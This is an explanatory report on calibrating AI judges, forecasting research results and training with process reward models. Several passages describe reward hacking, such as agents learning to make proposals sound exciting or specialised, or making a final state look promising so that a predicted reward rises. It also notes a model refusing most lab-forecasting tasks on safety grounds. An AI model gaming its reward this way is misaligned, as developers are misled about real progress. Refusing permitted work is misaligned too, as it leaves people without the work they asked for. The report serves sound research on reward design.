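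Training the agent doesn't change a separate judge's internal states, though it does change the work the judge reads. In *Calibrating LLM Judges*, Radharapu, Saxena and colleagues (2025) trained *linear probes*, simple models that read a judge's internal activations and estimate the probability that its verdict is correct. The judges compared pairs of answers, not long attempts by agents. For one judge with 70 billion parameters, the probe reduced expected calibration error (ECE) from 0.13 to 0.03 on questions with a correct answer. On JudgeBench, a set of hard comparisons that the probe had not been trained on, ECE fell from 0.15 to 0.08.

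The probes did worse on RewardBench, where the comparisons are easier. One smaller judge's stated confidence had an ECE of 0.01 there, compared with 0.19 for its probe. Radharapu and colleagues explain that a judge whose stated confidence is always near 100% looks well calibrated when nearly all its verdicts are right. A low ECE on one set of tasks therefore doesn't guarantee a low ECE on another. The probes don't change the verdicts, but a developer could use them to give doubtful verdicts less weight in training.

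An agent can also learn from its own forecasting errors. Hathidara trained the ALFWorld agent while it played, adding a reward based on the Brier score. Its expected calibration error fell from 0.42 to between 0.05 and 0.12, depending on the exact reward. Much of this improvement came from learning how rare success was. Only 6% of steps belonged to successful attempts, and the agent's average estimate across all steps fell from 48% to between 8% and 16%. Its ability to rank attempts at the same task did not measurably improve. In another game, TextWorld, that ability improved by 0.07 over the first three steps.

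### Forecasting events in the world

The best AI systems forecast world events about as well as expert humans. The forecasting platform Metaculus runs tournaments with questions such as how many cars Tesla will deliver in a quarter. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best AI systems by 0.26 points per question in the summer 2026 tournament. The difference was far from statistically significant, though four of the professionals beat every individual AI system. In the second quarter of 2025, the professionals had won by 20 points.

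A second benchmark, ForecastBench, compares AI systems with *superforecasters*, people with exceptional forecasting records. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* reported a Brier score of 0.101 for GPT-4.5, the best model at the time, and 0.081 for the superforecasters, and projected parity for late 2026. In July 2026, the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters.

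The comparison between superforecasters and newer systems is indirect, because the superforecasters last made predictions in 2024 and the newer systems answered different questions. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* stresses this point, though Good Judgment runs the superforecasters and has an interest in the result. Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, looked at questions taken from prediction markets, where forecasters receive the current market price, and found that none reliably beat it. A good score on these questions may therefore depend heavily on the market price, and no market exists for whether a particular customer will renew.

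The top systems are also more elaborate than a typical reward predictor. The winner of Metaculus's spring 2026 tournament ran several research tools for each question and combined repeated forecasts. Each of Metaculus's own entries used one model with a standard prompt, and only one finished in the top 20. A developer who needs to score thousands of rollouts may not be able to run such an elaborate system on each one.

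A reward predictor must also make *conditional* forecasts, such as how the chance of renewal changes if the agent issues a refund instead of sending a link. Alexander (2026) writes in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that models did significantly worse on such questions when the Forecasting Research Institute tested them about a year earlier. The experts Alexander spoke to expected gradual improvement and thought AI systems were still behind the best superforecasters.

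Even a correct conditional forecast can give the wrong reward. Suppose a company gives refunds mostly to customers who are already angry. Customers who receive refunds may then renew less often than others, even though a refund makes each of them more likely to stay. A predictor that has learned this pattern would discourage the agent from giving refunds. To reward the agent correctly, the predictor needs to estimate the refund's causal effect on each customer's chance of renewing.

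### When miscalibration harms training

Within a group of rollouts, miscalibration often does little damage if the ranking is right, because the best rollout still gets a positive advantage and the worst a negative one. Subtracting the group's average cancels a constant error, and dividing by the standard deviation also removes a uniform stretch of the true probabilities. A less regular distortion can still reverse the sign for rollouts in the middle. For example, if three rollouts have true success probabilities of 0.1, 0.6 and 0.8, the average is 0.5 and the middle rollout should get a small positive advantage. Predictions of 0.3, 0.4 and 0.95 keep the correct order but average 0.55, so the middle rollout gets a negative advantage.

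Comparing scores across tasks is riskier. Suppose that large and small accounts are equally likely to renew, but the judge gives large accounts 0.8 on average and small accounts 0.5. If the training program subtracts the same average score for every customer, it tends to reinforce whatever the agent does for large accounts and discourage whatever it does for small ones. These errors don't favour any particular reply, so they cancel out over many rollouts, but they make learning noisier. The harm lasts longer if the developer keeps the highest-scoring conversations and trains the agent to imitate them. Most would come from large accounts, so the agent would see few good examples of how to help small ones.

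Thresholds also depend on calibration. If a developer had given full reward to any code with an estimate of at least 0.7 from the ordinary reviewers in Kaddour and colleagues' study, 72% of the failed attempts would have received it. Barkan and colleagues found the same problem when they offered models a series of coding contracts that paid $1 for success and cost $1 for failure, chosen so that each model could complete about half. GPT-4.1 barely changed how often it accepted contracts after seeing its results, and its profit stayed near zero. Claude Sonnet 3.5 learned to accept only about half, and its profit rose even though its ranking of the tasks did not improve.

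Mixing predicted and observed outcomes can give an agent an incentive unrelated to success. Suppose an agent writes programs that all have a 50% chance of success, and the predictor gives each a 0.8 chance. To save money, the developer runs only the fast programs and uses predictions for the rest. Fast programs then receive an average reward of 0.5 and slow ones 0.8, so the agent learns to write slow programs. Choosing at random which programs to run would remove this incentive, though the mixture would still add noise. Yang and colleagues avoided mixing the two kinds of reward within a group by running either all of its programs or none.

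## How well models forecast research results

A language model can propose a research idea in minutes, but testing it may take hours or months. The experiment eventually produces a measured result, so researchers can ask models to forecast it beforehand and check the forecasts afterwards.

### Forecasting a single experiment

Bansal, Pareja and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?*, tested five recent models on eight small tasks from past data-science competitions, such as predicting taxi fares or recognising dog breeds. Each task started from a working program with a middling score. Three models proposed and made 288 changes to these programs. Half the requests were for an improvement and half were for a plausible change that would worsen the score, so that results would vary in both directions. After removing failed runs and unusable forecasts,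 the researchers analysed 269 of the changes.

The forecasting models received the task, the current program and its score, the idea and the change to the code, then predicted the new score. To put the tasks on a common scale, the researchers divided each change in score by the standard deviation of the changes on that task. Their main measure was *R*², the squared correlation between predicted and actual changes, which is 1 if the two have an exact linear relationship and 0 if they have none.

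| | *R*² | Direction right | Slope | Expected share of the best idea's gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.49 | 82% | 0.61 | 70% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.41 | 78% | 0.57 | 64% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.38 | 76% | 0.56 | 62% |
| GLM-5.3 | 0.18 | 72% | 0.25 | 42% |
| Kimi K3 | 0.13 | 69% | 0.21 | 36% |

One task was to predict which online requests for a free pizza would succeed. Fable 5.1 proposed adding a column that records whether the giver's username is known, which nearly reveals the outcome, since only successful requests have a giver. The score rose by 2.75 standard deviations. Opus 5.5, the best forecaster, had predicted a rise of 2.96, and Kimi K3 a fall of 0.54. On the dog-breed task, GPT-6 Astra had to find a harmful change and proposed penalising large weights in the initial classifier ten times as strongly. Opus 5.5 predicted a fall of 1.29, but the score rose by 1.00.

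Accuracy varied widely between tasks. Opus 5.5 had an *R*² of 0.94 on recognising toxic comments and 0.39 on dog breeds, and GPT-6 Astra ranged from 0.81 on one task to 0.02 on another. The overall figures may understate the models' forecasting ability because each idea ran only once, so some of the unexplained variation is luck that no forecaster could predict. They may also overstate how well the models would do in practice, because the deliberately bad ideas spread the results out. *R*² usually falls when results lie closer together, as they probably would if every idea were a serious attempt at improvement.

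The slope in the table shows how much the predicted change grew when the actual change grew by one standard deviation. All five slopes are below 1, and Bansal and colleagues conclude that the models underestimate large changes. When an idea raised the score by two standard deviations, for example, Opus 5.5 predicted about 1.2 on average. But a good forecaster with incomplete information should also have a slope below 1, because extreme results are partly luck. If every prediction equalled the average result of ideas the model can't tell apart, the slope would equal *R*². Opus 5.5's slope is higher than its *R*², so its forecasts were, if anything, too extreme. When it predicted a gain of one standard deviation, the actual gain averaged about 0.8 (its *R*² of 0.49 divided by its slope of 0.61).

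### What a forecast is worth when choosing

A research agent often has to pick one idea out of many. Bansal and colleagues estimate that the idea a model ranks first yields, on average, a fraction √*R*² of the best idea's gain, with both gains measured relative to the average idea. The last column of the table applies this formula.

Lee and colleagues prove the result behind it. Suppose that the actual and predicted gains of each idea are an independent draw from a joint normal distribution with correlation ρ, and that actual gains have standard deviation σ. An idea whose prediction is *z* standard deviations above average then has an expected gain of ρσ*z*. Let *e*ₖ be the average height of the largest of *k* draws from a standard normal distribution. The top-ranked idea's prediction is *e*ₖ standard deviations above average, so

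$$\mathbb{E}[\text{gain of top-ranked idea}] = \rho\,\sigma\,e_k, \qquad \mathbb{E}[\text{gain of best idea}] = \sigma\,e_k$$

and their ratio is ρ, or √*R*². For eight ideas, *e*ₖ is about 1.42. The best idea is therefore 1.42σ above average, and Opus 5.5's pick would be about 1.0σ above average.

The normal distribution is a doubtful assumption here because most of the ideas barely changed the score, while a few changed it a lot. The value of a pick therefore depends heavily on whether the model recognises the rare large gains. The rule's estimate for Opus 5.5 also varies by task, and is about 97% of the best gain on toxic comments but 62% on dog breeds. Bansal and colleagues did not test the rule by having models choose among the ideas.

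Under the same assumptions, the probability of putting the better of two ideas first is

$$p = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{\arcsin \rho}{\pi}$$

This gives about 75% for Opus 5.5 and 62% for Kimi K3, which allows a rough comparison with studies that report ranking accuracy.

### Learning from past results

Lee and colleagues proved that reasoning about an unrun program adds no new evidence. They also trained a 9-billion-parameter selector on 5,000 pairs of programs that had already run, to output the probability that each program will beat the other. On 12,438 new pairs, it chose the better program 79.4% of the time, up from 54.5% before training. General-purpose judges were right 53% to 62% of the time, but the strongest of them, DeepSeek-V3.2 and GPT-5.1, are much older than Opus 5.5.

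Many of the programs in the test pairs had also appeared in training, in other pairs. When both programs were new, accuracy was 71.5%. The untrained selector also did worse on these pairs, so they were harder in general. The 71.5% figure is more relevant to training an agent, which constantly writes new programs, although the selector had already seen the tasks in training. Observed results can also be imperfect guides. Running both programs and choosing the one with the better validation score, measured on held-out data, identifies the winner on the final test 72.2% of the time.

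A model can also use past results without being trained on them. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models as AI Research World Models*, put records of earlier experiments into the prompt of Claude Opus 5. The experiments tested changes to how language models are trained or run, and had used about 172,000 GPU-hours. Accuracy was measured by *rank correlation*, which is 1 if the predicted and actual orders match and averages 0 for random orders. Records from the same research setting raised the average correlation from 0.51 to 0.77. With records only from other settings, the average rose from 0.63 to 0.73.

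Wang and colleagues varied the amount of reasoning in only one setting. Raising it from the lowest to the highest level improved the correlation only from 0.61 to 0.65, while adding records at the lowest level improved it to 0.89. They also compared 13 models in that setting, and the worst model with records beat the best one without them. Some of the improvement from records may come from close resemblance between experiments, because simply averaging the results of the most similar past experiments gave a correlation of 0.78.

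Predictions based on similarity can fail when the setting changes. A training algorithm called Muon had helped in most other settings, so the simple method predicted that a variant of Muon would help in a new one. But the new setting already used Muon, and the variant made performance worse. Opus 5 predicted the loss almost exactly, even without records.

In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) collected pairs of methods from conference papers and had models predict, from written descriptions, which one had won on more benchmarks. A prediction counted as correct only if the model picked the winner in both orders of presentation. A model that guessed at random each time would score 25%, while one that picked without insight but stuck to its choice when the order changed would score 50%. GPT-4.1 scored about 51% on 1,585 pairs, each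 with at least one idea published after its training data ended. Training it on 6,000 earlier pairs raised this to 77%. Training it to write out its reasoning first left it at about 48%, perhaps because the reasoning it was trained on came from the original GPT-4.1, which had scored little better than an uninformed model.

In *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan, 2026), a model with only 8 billion parameters scored 77.1%, compared with 61.1% for GPT-5, on ideas from the same period and public leaderboards as its training ideas. On newer ideas from fields other than language processing, it fell to 46%, level with GPT-5, and the best of the paper's other versions reached 49%. The second test included pairs of ideas with closer results, which explains part of the fall, but much of the trained model's advantage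 also disappeared outside the field it had learned from.

### Choosing which experiments to run

Foster, Al Omari and colleagues (2026), in *AI Research Preference Models*, used forecasts inside a research agent at Meta that improved its programs step by step over 24 hours. At each step, the agent wrote 15 candidate programs, a language model compared them in a knockout tournament, and only the winner ran in full. The language model had no special training, but it could read earlier programs and their scores.

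On 20 research tasks, scored from 0 (the worst result observed) to 1 (the best published result), choosing candidates at random gave an average score of 0.684. Using the judge to choose raised the average to 0.711, and letting the judge run pilot experiments of up to five minutes raised it to 0.729. When Foster and colleagues ran every candidate and kept the one with the best validation score, without counting the extra time, the average was 0.748. Forecasts alone therefore achieved about 40% of the improvement gained by running every candidate, and forecasts with pilots about 70%. Both methods matched the original agent's final score after roughly 15 hours, but a run with either method beat a run without it only about 59% of the time.

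Pilots help because they provide new evidence. In a separate test on pairs of programs, three leading models that only read the code and its history were right 65–67% of the time. Accuracy was 78.5% with five-minute pilots and 84.0% with four-hour pilots. The pilots were less reliable when the agent saved time by using only part of the data, or removed a feature of the training procedure that the full program needed.

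Lee and colleagues replaced nearly all the runs in two research agents with their trained selector. One agent's average time per task fell from 3,711 to 497 seconds, with almost no change in score (0.616 to 0.609). The score fell to 0.484 with a selector that was right on only 56% of pairs. These averages are imprecise because they cover ten tasks with one run each, but they suggest that a fast selector needs to be well above chance to be worth using.

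The benefit can also accumulate over several rounds. Wang and colleagues had a model choose three experiments in each of eight rounds, with new candidates each time. Starting with records from the same setting raised the best gain the model found by 16%, and starting with records from other settings raised it by 12%.

### Laboratory experiments

In *Science Prediction Universe* (Tu, Liu and colleagues, 2026), agents forecast the results of experiments in chemistry, materials science, biology and medicine. For example, an agent might have to rank 13 versions of a chemical reaction by yield. It could search the web, install scientific software and run calculations for up to eight hours, but the rules prohibited looking up the study's results.

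On 100 tasks built from recent papers, the models' average rank correlations ranged from 0.227 to 0.478, after an adjustment for the different sets of tasks they completed. Opus 5.5 had the highest average but refused more than half the tasks on safety grounds. Across all scored attempts, models put a median of 64% of pairs in the right order. Tu and colleagues had chosen many of these tasks partly for their difficulty, judged mainly by GPT-6 Astra's scores in pilot runs. On another 16 tasks, which came from unpublished experiments and were not selected by model scores, most averages were between 0.2 and 0.4.

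How well agents can predict an experiment's result depends on what the researchers measure. Every agent ranked a set of battery electrolytes almost correctly by conductivity, with correlations of 0.89 to 0.95. When the agents ranked the same electrolytes by the range of voltages they can withstand, the correlations were between −0.55 and 0.07.

The agents' rankings agreed with one another more closely (0.52) than with the measurements (0.33). As with the forecasts of coding success, agreement among models was weak evidence that they were right. The agents often assumed that results rise or fall steadily with some simple property, and many calculated quantities that were easy to work out but didn't determine the outcome. GPT-6 Astra scored no higher at its maximum reasoning setting, although it typically took 4.8 times as long.

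Other tests outside machine learning measure different abilities. Wen and colleagues describe a neuroscience test in which models had to tell a real abstract from a copy with altered results. They consider this easier than forecasting, and even a small model trained for the task scored above 80%. According to Bansal and colleagues, models overestimate the size of experimental effects in social science.

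### Comparisons with human experts

Human experts also find research results hard to predict. Wen and colleagues asked 25 language-processing researchers to compare 45 pairs of ideas on topics they knew. Five researchers judged each pair, and their majority vote was right 48.9% of the time. The best researcher on each topic, chosen with hindsight, gave a combined accuracy of 60.0%. The trained model, which could also retrieve earlier papers, scored 64.4%. The model judged 29 pairs correctly and the majority vote 22, but 45 pairs are too few to estimate the difference precisely.

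*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) compared models with experts at planning a series of experiments. The model or person designed each experiment, a separate coding agent carried it out, and the designer used the result to plan the next one. Each attempt could use up to 40 hours of GPU time. The standard for each of the eight tasks was the best human attempt, drawn from a pool of 24 experts. Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient as that standard (95% interval 1.15 to 4.37), meaning it typically needed less than half as much GPU time to reach the same score.

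This result is possible even if single forecasts are only moderately accurate, because feedback from each experiment lets a researcher correct a bad guess. Jaffe and Sherburn deliberately chose tasks with quick feedback. If a result takes three months to arrive, the first forecast matters much more.

### Ideas before and after execution

*The Ideation–Execution Gap* (Si, Hashimoto and Yang, 2025) tested whether experts can judge research ideas that nobody has tried. The ideas came from an earlier study, in which reviewers scored proposals by human experts and by an agent built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. All the ideas were new ways of prompting language models, on topics such as factual accuracy, social bias and mathematics. The reviewers rated the agent's ideas significantly higher than the human experts' for novelty, excitement, expected effectiveness and overall quality.

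Then 43 researchers each carried out one idea. People had written 19 of the ideas and the model had written 24. The researchers chose their preferred topics, but Si and colleagues assigned the ideas within those topics at random and did not reveal who had written them. The researchers could adjust details such as the datasets, but not the proposed method. They spent 103 hours on average, and each wrote a short paper. Fifty-eight expert reviewers, who also did not know where the ideas came from, scored the papers and the code.

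| Average score out of 10 | Before execution | After execution |
|---|---|---|
| Effectiveness, human ideas | 4.83 | 4.78 |
| Effectiveness, model's ideas | 6.00 | 4.13 |
| Overall, human ideas | 4.60 | 3.97 |
| Overall, model's ideas | 5.38 | 3.41 |

The scores of the model's ideas fell significantly more than those of the human ideas on all four measures. Their effectiveness score fell by 1.88 points, compared with 0.05 for the human ideas. Stricter reviewing alone can't explain this, because it would have lowered the human ideas' scores as well. The model's apparent advantage disappeared after execution. The human ideas then had higher averages on every measure, but with only 43 ideas these differences were not statistically significant, so they don't establish that the model's ideas were worse.

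Six of the model's proposals included studies with human evaluators, which the researchers replaced with automatic evaluation to save time and money. Reviewers had been impressed by one proposal's plan to recruit native speakers of several languages, and the change later counted against that proposal. But the gap remained when Si and colleagues excluded all six ideas.

A more general explanation is that the first reviewers often took success for granted. One wrote, "Assuming the experiments are successful and thorough, it would be a solid paper". Reviewers who had the results could see that a method barely beat a simple alternative, cost too much to run or had weak evidence behind it. For example, an elaborate method for making responses more empathetic did not clearly outperform a basic prompt asking for empathy.

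Reviewers' scores before execution also poorly predicted which individual ideas would do well. Their correlation with later scores was mostly weak, and for excitement about the model's ideas it was moderately negative. This matters for training because a developer would compare several ideas from the same model. The reviewers overrated the model's ideas even though nobody had trained it on their scores. If their scores before execution supplied the reward, the agent could learn to write exciting proposals with little improvement in the results.

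Si and colleagues suggest training predictors on the results of executed ideas instead. Wen and colleagues tested their predictor on 33 comparisons between ideas from the same earlier study and existing methods. It was right on 21 (63.6%), which could be due to chance. The ideas in both studies were all narrow in scope and were written either by people or by a 2024 model, so the results may not apply to current models or other kinds of research.

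### No pressure to fool the forecaster

In all of these tests, the ideas came from people or models that had not been trained to get high forecasts. Bansal and colleagues came closest when they asked models for harmful changes that looked reasonable, but those models never received the forecasts, so they could not learn which kinds of proposal the forecasters overrated.

Foster and colleagues chose the highest-ranked of 15 programs, which may be one that the predictor overrates. But this selection does not change the model that writes the programs, so the next 15 are no more likely to include overrated ones. Reinforcement learning changes that model, so overrated programs can become more common as training continues. The drops in accuracy on unseen programs and unfamiliar fields occurred without any such training.

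Wen and colleagues looked for superficial features that might mislead their predictor. Adding the names of famous laboratories to the losing ideas made little difference. They also used a language model to suggest other features and tested 289 of them. One was whether an idea was tailored to a specific problem. The predictor was right on 81% of pairs when the more specialised idea had won, but on only 62% when it had lost. An agent rewarded by this predictor could learn to make its ideas sound more specialised whether or not they worked better, and the developer could not detect this from the predictor's 77% accuracy on published ideas.

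## Training on step scores estimated from sampled continuations

Developers usually train process reward models, which score an attempt step by step, on Monte Carlo estimates of the chance that it will succeed.

### From continuations to step scores

To label one step, a developer stops a recorded attempt just after it and saves the state at that point, *c*. A policy then continues from *c* to the end *K* separate times. A checker gives each continuation *j* a result *z*ⱼ, which is 1 for success and 0 for failure. The *soft label* is the share of continuations that succeed, and the *hard label* is 1 if any of them does:

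$$\hat y_{\text{soft}} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{j=1}^{K} z_j, \qquad \hat y_{\text{hard}} = \max_{j}\, z_j$$

After labelling the steps of many attempts, the developer fits a model whose score *r*(*c*) makes this penalty as small as possible on average:

$$-\left[\hat y \log r(c) + (1-\hat y)\log\big(1-r(c)\big)\right]$$

The best score for steps that the model can't tell apart is their average label. With soft labels, the model therefore learns to estimate *p*, the policy's chance of success from that point. With hard labels, it learns to estimate the chance of at least one success in *K* tries, which is 1 − (1 − *p*)ᴷ. If *K* is 8, this is 0.83 when *p* is 0.2 and above 0.99 when *p* is 0.5, so hard labels barely distinguish an even chance of success from near certainty.

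Soft labels are right on average, but each one has a standard error of

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{K}}$$

When the true chance of success *p* is 0.5 and the developer samples *K* = 8 continuations, the standard error of a step's score is about 0.18, and halving it takes 32 continuations. The error matters most when a developer compares neighbouring steps. If a step raises the chance of success from 0.5 to 0.6, its label with *K* = 8 is lower than the previous step's label about a quarter of the time. Fitting one model to many labels averages out some of this noise.

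The labels also take a lot of compute, since a 20-step attempt needs 160 continuations at eight per step. *From Static to Dynamic* (Ma, Qi and colleagues, 2025) starts with six continuations and adds more, up to 32, only where the estimate is still uncertain. Steps that nearly always lead to success or failure need few continuations. At a success probability of *p* = 0.95, for example, eight give a standard error of 0.08.

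### The chance of success depends on the policy

A Monte Carlo label measures how likely one particular policy is to succeed after a given step, which can be a poor guide to whether the step is correct. Suppose the task is to add the whole numbers from 1 to 40 that are not multiples of 3. A good first step is to add all the numbers from 1 to 40, which gives 820. Here are invented results for two policies that continue from a correct and an incorrect version of that step.

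| First step | Strong policy succeeds | Weak policy succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| "The numbers add up to 820" (correct) | 8 of 8 | 2 of 8 |
| "The numbers add up to 800" (wrong) | 6 of 8 | 0 of 8 |

The strong policy usually rechecks the sum and corrects it, so the wrong step gets a soft label of 0.75 and a hard label of 1. The weak policy never corrects the mistake. It also tends to miscount the multiples of 3, so even the correct step gets a soft label of only 0.25.

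*Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* treats the 0.75 as a false positive and the 0.25 as a false negative, on the grounds that a step's correctness shouldn't depend on which policy continues from it. That objection is fair if the developer wants to find mistakes, but it doesn't apply if the goal is to forecast results, because both labels describe what these policies would achieve.

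A forecaster does have a problem if the labels come from a different policy than the agent. Qiao, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Process Reward Modeling with Reliability- and Conservatism-Aware Bayesian Belief*, split the error of a score into two parts. Let *q* be the true chance of success from state *c*, either for the policy that produced the labels or for the agent:

$$r(c) - q_{\text{agent}}(c) = \big[r(c) - q_{\text{label}}(c)\big] + \big[q_{\text{label}}(c) - q_{\text{agent}}(c)\big]$$

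The first bracket is the model's own error, and the second is the mismatch between the policies. Qiao and colleagues measured both on mathematics problems with images. When they removed the mismatch, errors centred on zero for familiar kinds of problem but were much larger on a geometry collection left out of training. When a weaker policy generated the continuations, the scores were too high on both familiar and unfamiliar problems.

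Their remedy combines several reward models and gives more weight to the lower predictions. This suits their purpose of choosing among answers from a fixed, weaker policy. In reinforcement learning, the agent changes with every update. If it improves, old labels will be too low, and lowering the scores would increase the error.

### Gains and setbacks in mathematics

In *Math-Shepherd*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2023) used Monte Carlo labels so that people would not have to mark every step of a solution. They defined the quality of a step as its potential to lead to the correct answer. They labelled about 440,000 solutions by having a 7-billion-parameter model continue from each step eight times. They then trained two small models with *proximal policy optimisation* (PPO), a reinforcement-learning method that limits how far each update can move the policy. In one version of the training, the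 models received a score after every step, and in the other they received a single score at the end from an outcome reward model.

| Accuracy | Before reinforcement learning | Single score at the end | Step scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA2-7B, school problems | 66.6% | 70.8% | 73.2% |
| LLaMA2-7B, competition problems | 19.2% | 20.8% | 21.6% |
| Mistral-7B, school problems | 77.9% | 81.8% | 84.1% |
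| Mistral-7B, competition problems | 28.6% | 31.3% | 33.0% |

Step scores added between 0.8 and 2.4 points. But both rewards in this comparison were predictions, so the experiment doesn't show that step scores are better rewards than observed outcomes. The researchers had the correct answers and could have rewarded the models for reaching them.

About a year later, Alibaba's Qwen team had less success with the same method. In *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025) trained process reward models on labels from three sources and tested them in two ways. One test was to find the first mistake in a solution, scored by F1, here the harmonic mean of a model's accuracy on flawed solutions and its accuracy on correct ones. The other was to pick the best of eight solutions to a problem.

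| Source of the step labels | Labelled examples | Finding mistakes (F1) | Accuracy of the chosen answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monte Carlo estimates | 860,000 | 40.1 | 65.9% |
| A language-model judge | 860,000 | 46.5 | 65.3% |
| People | 264,000 | 56.5 | 64.9% |

Monte Carlo labels were clearly the worst for finding mistakes, despite the larger dataset. They were the best for choosing answers, which fits with what they measure, but the differences were small. None of the three models beat a majority vote among the eight answers, which was right 66.2% of the time.

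Zhang and colleagues also point out that Monte Carlo scores should be combined differently from scores that give the probability that a single step is correct. Multiplying can make sense for single-step probabilities, but a Monte Carlo score already covers the steps still to come, so multiplying counts the same risk repeatedly. For example, three steps that each have an 80% chance of leading to success would get a combined score of 0.51. In their tests, the last step's score alone worked best for models trained on Monte Carlo labels.

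Researchers got cleaner labels by keeping only solutions where the Monte Carlo estimate and a language-model judge agreed on the location of the first mistake. About 40% of the data remained, and a model trained on it found mistakes about as well as one trained on all of the judge's labels. After filtering, hard labels worked much better than soft ones. A developer who needs forecasts still has reason to prefer soft labels, because hard labels overstate the chance of success.

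*SCAN* (2025) attributes most of the noise in Monte Carlo labels to the limitations of the model that writes the continuations. *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* addresses the noise that arises when that model is good enough to repair mistakes. A judge reads each successful continuation, and if the continuation explicitly corrects the step being labeled, it counts as a failure for that step. After training on these labels, the process reward model rescores the data. Where its score differs from a label by more than a set amount, the score replaces the label, and training starts again. F1 rose from 30.4 with the original labels to 44.3 with the judge's corrections, and to 57.4 when rescoring was added.

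The corrected model was also better at choosing among eight answers, with 75.9% accuracy compared with 71.5%, although a majority vote achieved 75.8%. But the first correction deliberately moves the labels away from the chance of success. In the example above, it would lower the label for the wrong sum from 0.75 to 0, even though the strong policy usually solves the problem from there. That would be a poor forecast for an agent that is allowed to make mistakes as long as it fixes them.

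The AI company DeepSeek set process reward models aside while developing its reasoning model R1. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026), which reconstructs the histories of several research projects, lists DeepSeek's reasons. A single step in general reasoning is hard to define, and the correctness of an intermediate step is hard to judge. Using a model to score the steps also "inevitably leads to reward hacking", in which the policy raises its score without solving the task better, and the scoring model then needs retraining.

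DeepSeek instead used fixed rules to reward correct final answers and the right format. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports that the first version trained this way, R1-Zero, solved 77.9% of the problems in a 2024 competition for strong high-school students. Step scores are therefore not necessary when a program can check the final answer. According to the report, checking software work took too long for large-scale reinforcement learning, and R1 improved little on such tasks. For work without a reliable check, such as writing, DeepSeek ran reinforcement learning for only a few hundred steps. These results are strong evidence against step scores where outcomes are quick and easy to check, but they don't show what to do where outcomes are slow or hard to check.

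### How large the overestimates are

In *Know What You Don't Know*, Park, Greenewald and colleagues (2025) compared the scores of a leading process reward model with the actual success rates of six language models. To estimate those rates, they sampled continuations after every step of each model's solutions and counted how many succeeded. The expected calibration error ranged from 0.10 to 0.28 on a standard set of competition problems, and from 0.24 to 0.51 on harder problems from the AIME competition.

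The error of 0.51 is for a small reasoning model that solves only 14% of the AIME problems. Overestimates accounted for 97% of the squared error. The scores were generally most inflated for weak models and hard problems. Park and colleagues find this unsurprising, because the process reward model receives no information about which language model will continue the solution.

Some of the inflation arises because the Qwen team trained the scoring model on filtered hard labels to recognise correct steps. Even a perfect predictor of unfiltered hard labels would give 0.83 to a state from which one continuation in five succeeds, so treating such a score as a probability of success overestimates that probability.

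Park and colleagues corrected the scores with *quantile regression*. They replaced the model's output layer with one that predicts several quantiles of the chance of success, such as the 10%, 50% and 90% quantiles. For a quantile β, a prediction *r̂* and a measured success rate *p̃*, the penalty is

$$\beta\,\max(0,\ \tilde p-\hat r) + (1-\beta)\,\max(0,\ \hat r-\tilde p)$$

At β = 0.1, the loss penalizes a prediction that is too high nine times as heavily as one that is too low by the same amount, so the model learns a cautious estimate that the true chance should exceed in about 90% of cases. Training on data from 500 questions reduced the calibration error of the middle estimate to between 0.09 and 0.15 on the standard problems and to below 0.10 on the AIME. For the small reasoning model, the error fell from 0.51 to 0.07.

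Simpler corrections that apply one rule to every score did worse, especially on the AIME. Quantile regression can take account of the type of question and how far the solution has got. *Distributional Process Reward Models* (2026) criticises this method for fitting a fixed set of quantiles separately, and instead models the whole distribution of success probabilities.

The lowest corrected error, 0.004, means little because the model solved only 0.4% of the AIME problems, so scoring nearly every step close to zero would give about the same error. The correction also applies to one language model at a time, so a developer who used it during reinforcement learning would have to keep sampling continuations as the agent changed.

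Poor estimates also make step scores less useful after training. *Limits of PRM-Guided Tree Search for Mathematical Reasoning with LLMs* (2025) tested methods that use the scores to decide which partial solutions to extend. These methods used more compute than sampling complete solutions and keeping the highest-scoring one, but worked no better. The scores estimated the chance of success poorly and became less reliable as the reasoning got longer.

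### Rewarding agents for progress

Xi and colleagues train their process reward model for agents, AgentPRM, to predict two quantities. *Promise* is the chance of eventual success after an action, written *Q*. *Progress* is the change in that chance since the previous action:

$$\text{progress}_t = Q(s_t,a_t) - Q(s_{t-1},a_{t-1})$$

If a web agent has a 40% chance of posting a comment, and opening the login page raises this to 50%, the action has a promise of 0.5 (the new chance of success) and a progress of 0.1 (the increase). AgentPRM's training penalty has one term for errors in promise and another for errors in progress. Removing the progress term made the agents perform worse.

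The difference matters for rewards. An agent that received its promise as a reward after every step would earn more by taking longer, since 20 steps at 0.8 add up to 16 and five steps to only 4. Progress doesn't have this problem, because the changes over a whole attempt cancel except at the ends:

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} \big(Q_t - Q_{t-1}\big) = Q_T - Q_0$$

If *Q*_T is the observed outcome, errors in the intermediate predictions change which steps get the credit but not the total. If the outcome arrives late, *Q*_T is itself a prediction, and an agent can raise its total by making the final state look promising.

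Xi and colleagues also use *temporal-difference learning* to label the steps. They sample 16 complete attempts at each task and label the last step of each with the actual result. The label for an earlier step combines that result with the model's own predictions for the steps in between. On three kinds of task, Monte Carlo labels required 1.5 to 2.8 times as much generated text and gave worse results.

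Xi and colleagues tested AgentPRM mainly as a guide for search, in which the agent tries several actions at each step and keeps the highest-scoring ones. In a simulated online shop, a 3-billion-parameter agent succeeded on 76% of tasks when guided by AgentPRM, compared with 57% when guided by an outcome reward model. In a game about crafting items, the figures were 57% and 43%. They also used AgentPRM's scores as rewards for PPO in two environments, where training was steadier and more effective than with the other reward models.

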